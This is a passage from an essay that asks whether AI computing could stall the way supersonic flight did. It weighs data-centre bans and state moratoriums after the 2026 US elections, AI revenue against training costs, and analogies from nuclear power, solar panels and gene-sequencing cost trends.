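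Until the elections it had stopped very little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis of about 21 gigawatts of projects in areas with local bans. The audit, which left out a statewide freeze on permits in Texas, found that only about 2.3 gigawatts would probably be delayed. Most of the bans did not apply to the projects because of their site, permit or timing.

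Geography explains part of the difference from supersonic flight. A supersonic airliner makes a sonic boom along its whole route, so one national ban closed every overland route. A data center developer who loses a vote in one town can try another, because users rarely care where the computers are. Developers can also meet many objections by paying for grid upgrades or changing the cooling system, whereas Boeing could not have made the 2707 quiet by spending more.

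State governments are a bigger threat than towns. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis just before the elections, reported that about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the top 20 states was already under construction. It expected the country to add 62 gigawatts in 2028, but construction had not started on most of that, and Texas accounts for nearly 30% of it. Governor Greg Abbott had halted environmental permits for data centres in Texas in September. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him, campaigned on a moratorium that would last until the state passes new rules. The article estimated that if she won, the freeze could last between eight months and a year.

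Several other states may follow. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) counts 35% of the newly elected governors as supporting bans or moratoriums, and another 59% as supporting regulation or conditions. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate that the elections put another 191 gigawatts of planned capacity at risk. That capacity is three times what SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028, so it must include many projects that are years away or that nobody would have built anyway.

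A one-year delay in Texas would postpone less than a third of one year's American additions, while the ban on supersonic flight has lasted more than fifty years. But opponents of the American supersonic airliner won in 1971 partly because its finances already looked bad. Opponents of data centres would have a much better chance of stopping them if AI revenue disappointed investors.

### Other ways to save time

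After aircraft speeds levelled off, airlines carried more people mainly by running more flights, which did not shorten anyone's journey. Many computing jobs, by contrast, can be split across many machines and finish sooner. Lemire pointed out in 2015 that computing power was still accumulating in the cloud, in millions of shared processors that were individually unimpressive. Training AI models suits this arrangement especially well. Better software also makes up for slow chips, whereas an airline has no comparable way to make its existing aircraft faster.

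Passengers found substitutes for speed, which reduced the demand for it. Lemire suggests that in-flight wifi makes up for the lack of supersonic flights, and a video call can replace the trip. Cheap AI models could similarly reduce the demand for expensive ones. Raffel cites reports that models anyone can download, with the right software around them, now approach the best coding systems of late 2025 and run on ordinary home computers. He would rather see researchers shrink good models than build bigger ones. If he is right, AI would still get cheaper for users every year, but companies would have less reason to pay for the next large training run.

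### Is AI computing's Concorde?

Someone who accepts Cegłowski's argument can fit AI into it as computing's Concorde, a remarkable machine that depends on outside funding. British and French taxpayers paid to develop Concorde, and investors are paying for much of AI. The Irish economist John FitzGerald (2026), in *I’ve done some sums*, finds it hard to see how investors will get a return.

Concorde earned British Airways an operating profit but never repaid its development cost. An AI company could similarly earn more from each answer than the answer costs to compute, but never recover what it spent on training. It would then have good reason to keep running its existing models, as airlines kept flying Concorde for 27 years, but not to train more expensive ones. The most advanced models could stop improving even while AI remained useful and popular.

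Sales are the best evidence that computing is not where aviation was in 1970. Concorde found almost no buyers, whereas Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown more than fivefold since it announced its new data centres. TSMC's record profits are weaker evidence, because AI companies can buy chips with investors' money. The deciding question is whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost of training models as well as running them, and so far they have not.

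### Nuclear power, solar panels and gene sequencing

One objection to the comparison is that aviation is a single case, which shows that a fast trend can stop but not how often that happens. Whether progress in aviation stopped also depends on the measure. Lemire notes that air fares fell by half in real terms over a few decades in which speed did not improve.

The history of nuclear power supports Cegłowski's argument. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had about 100. The two newest, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. South Korea built reactors at falling cost for decades, so physics does not explain the American problems. Lawsuits and new safety rules delayed American reactors while the owners paid interest on their loans, though opponents seldom got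 reactors banned outright. Delays could hurt data centres in the same way, and the chips bought for them also lose value as better ones come out.

Solar panels show that a subsidised technology need not stall. For decades they made economic sense only on satellites, in calculators and in places far from the grid. Governments, above all Germany's after 2000, then paid people to install them, and manufacturers learned to make them cheaply. The price per watt has fallen more than 300-fold since the mid-1970s, halving about every six years. Concorde's makers sold too few aircraft to learn this way. AI companies have far more customers, and the price of a given AI ability is falling much faster than that of solar panels did.

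Gene sequencing is the clearest case of progress in bursts. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of reading one human genome:

| Period | Cost at start and end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | $95 million to $7 million | 1.6 years |
| 2007–2011 | $7 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| 2011–2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 2.7 years |

The burst came when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. In 2007, a forecaster extending the earlier trend would have expected a genome to cost about $1.3 million in 2011, roughly 170 times the actual cost. A forecast made in 2011 by extending the burst would have been far too low, putting the cost at about a hundredth of a cent by 2022.
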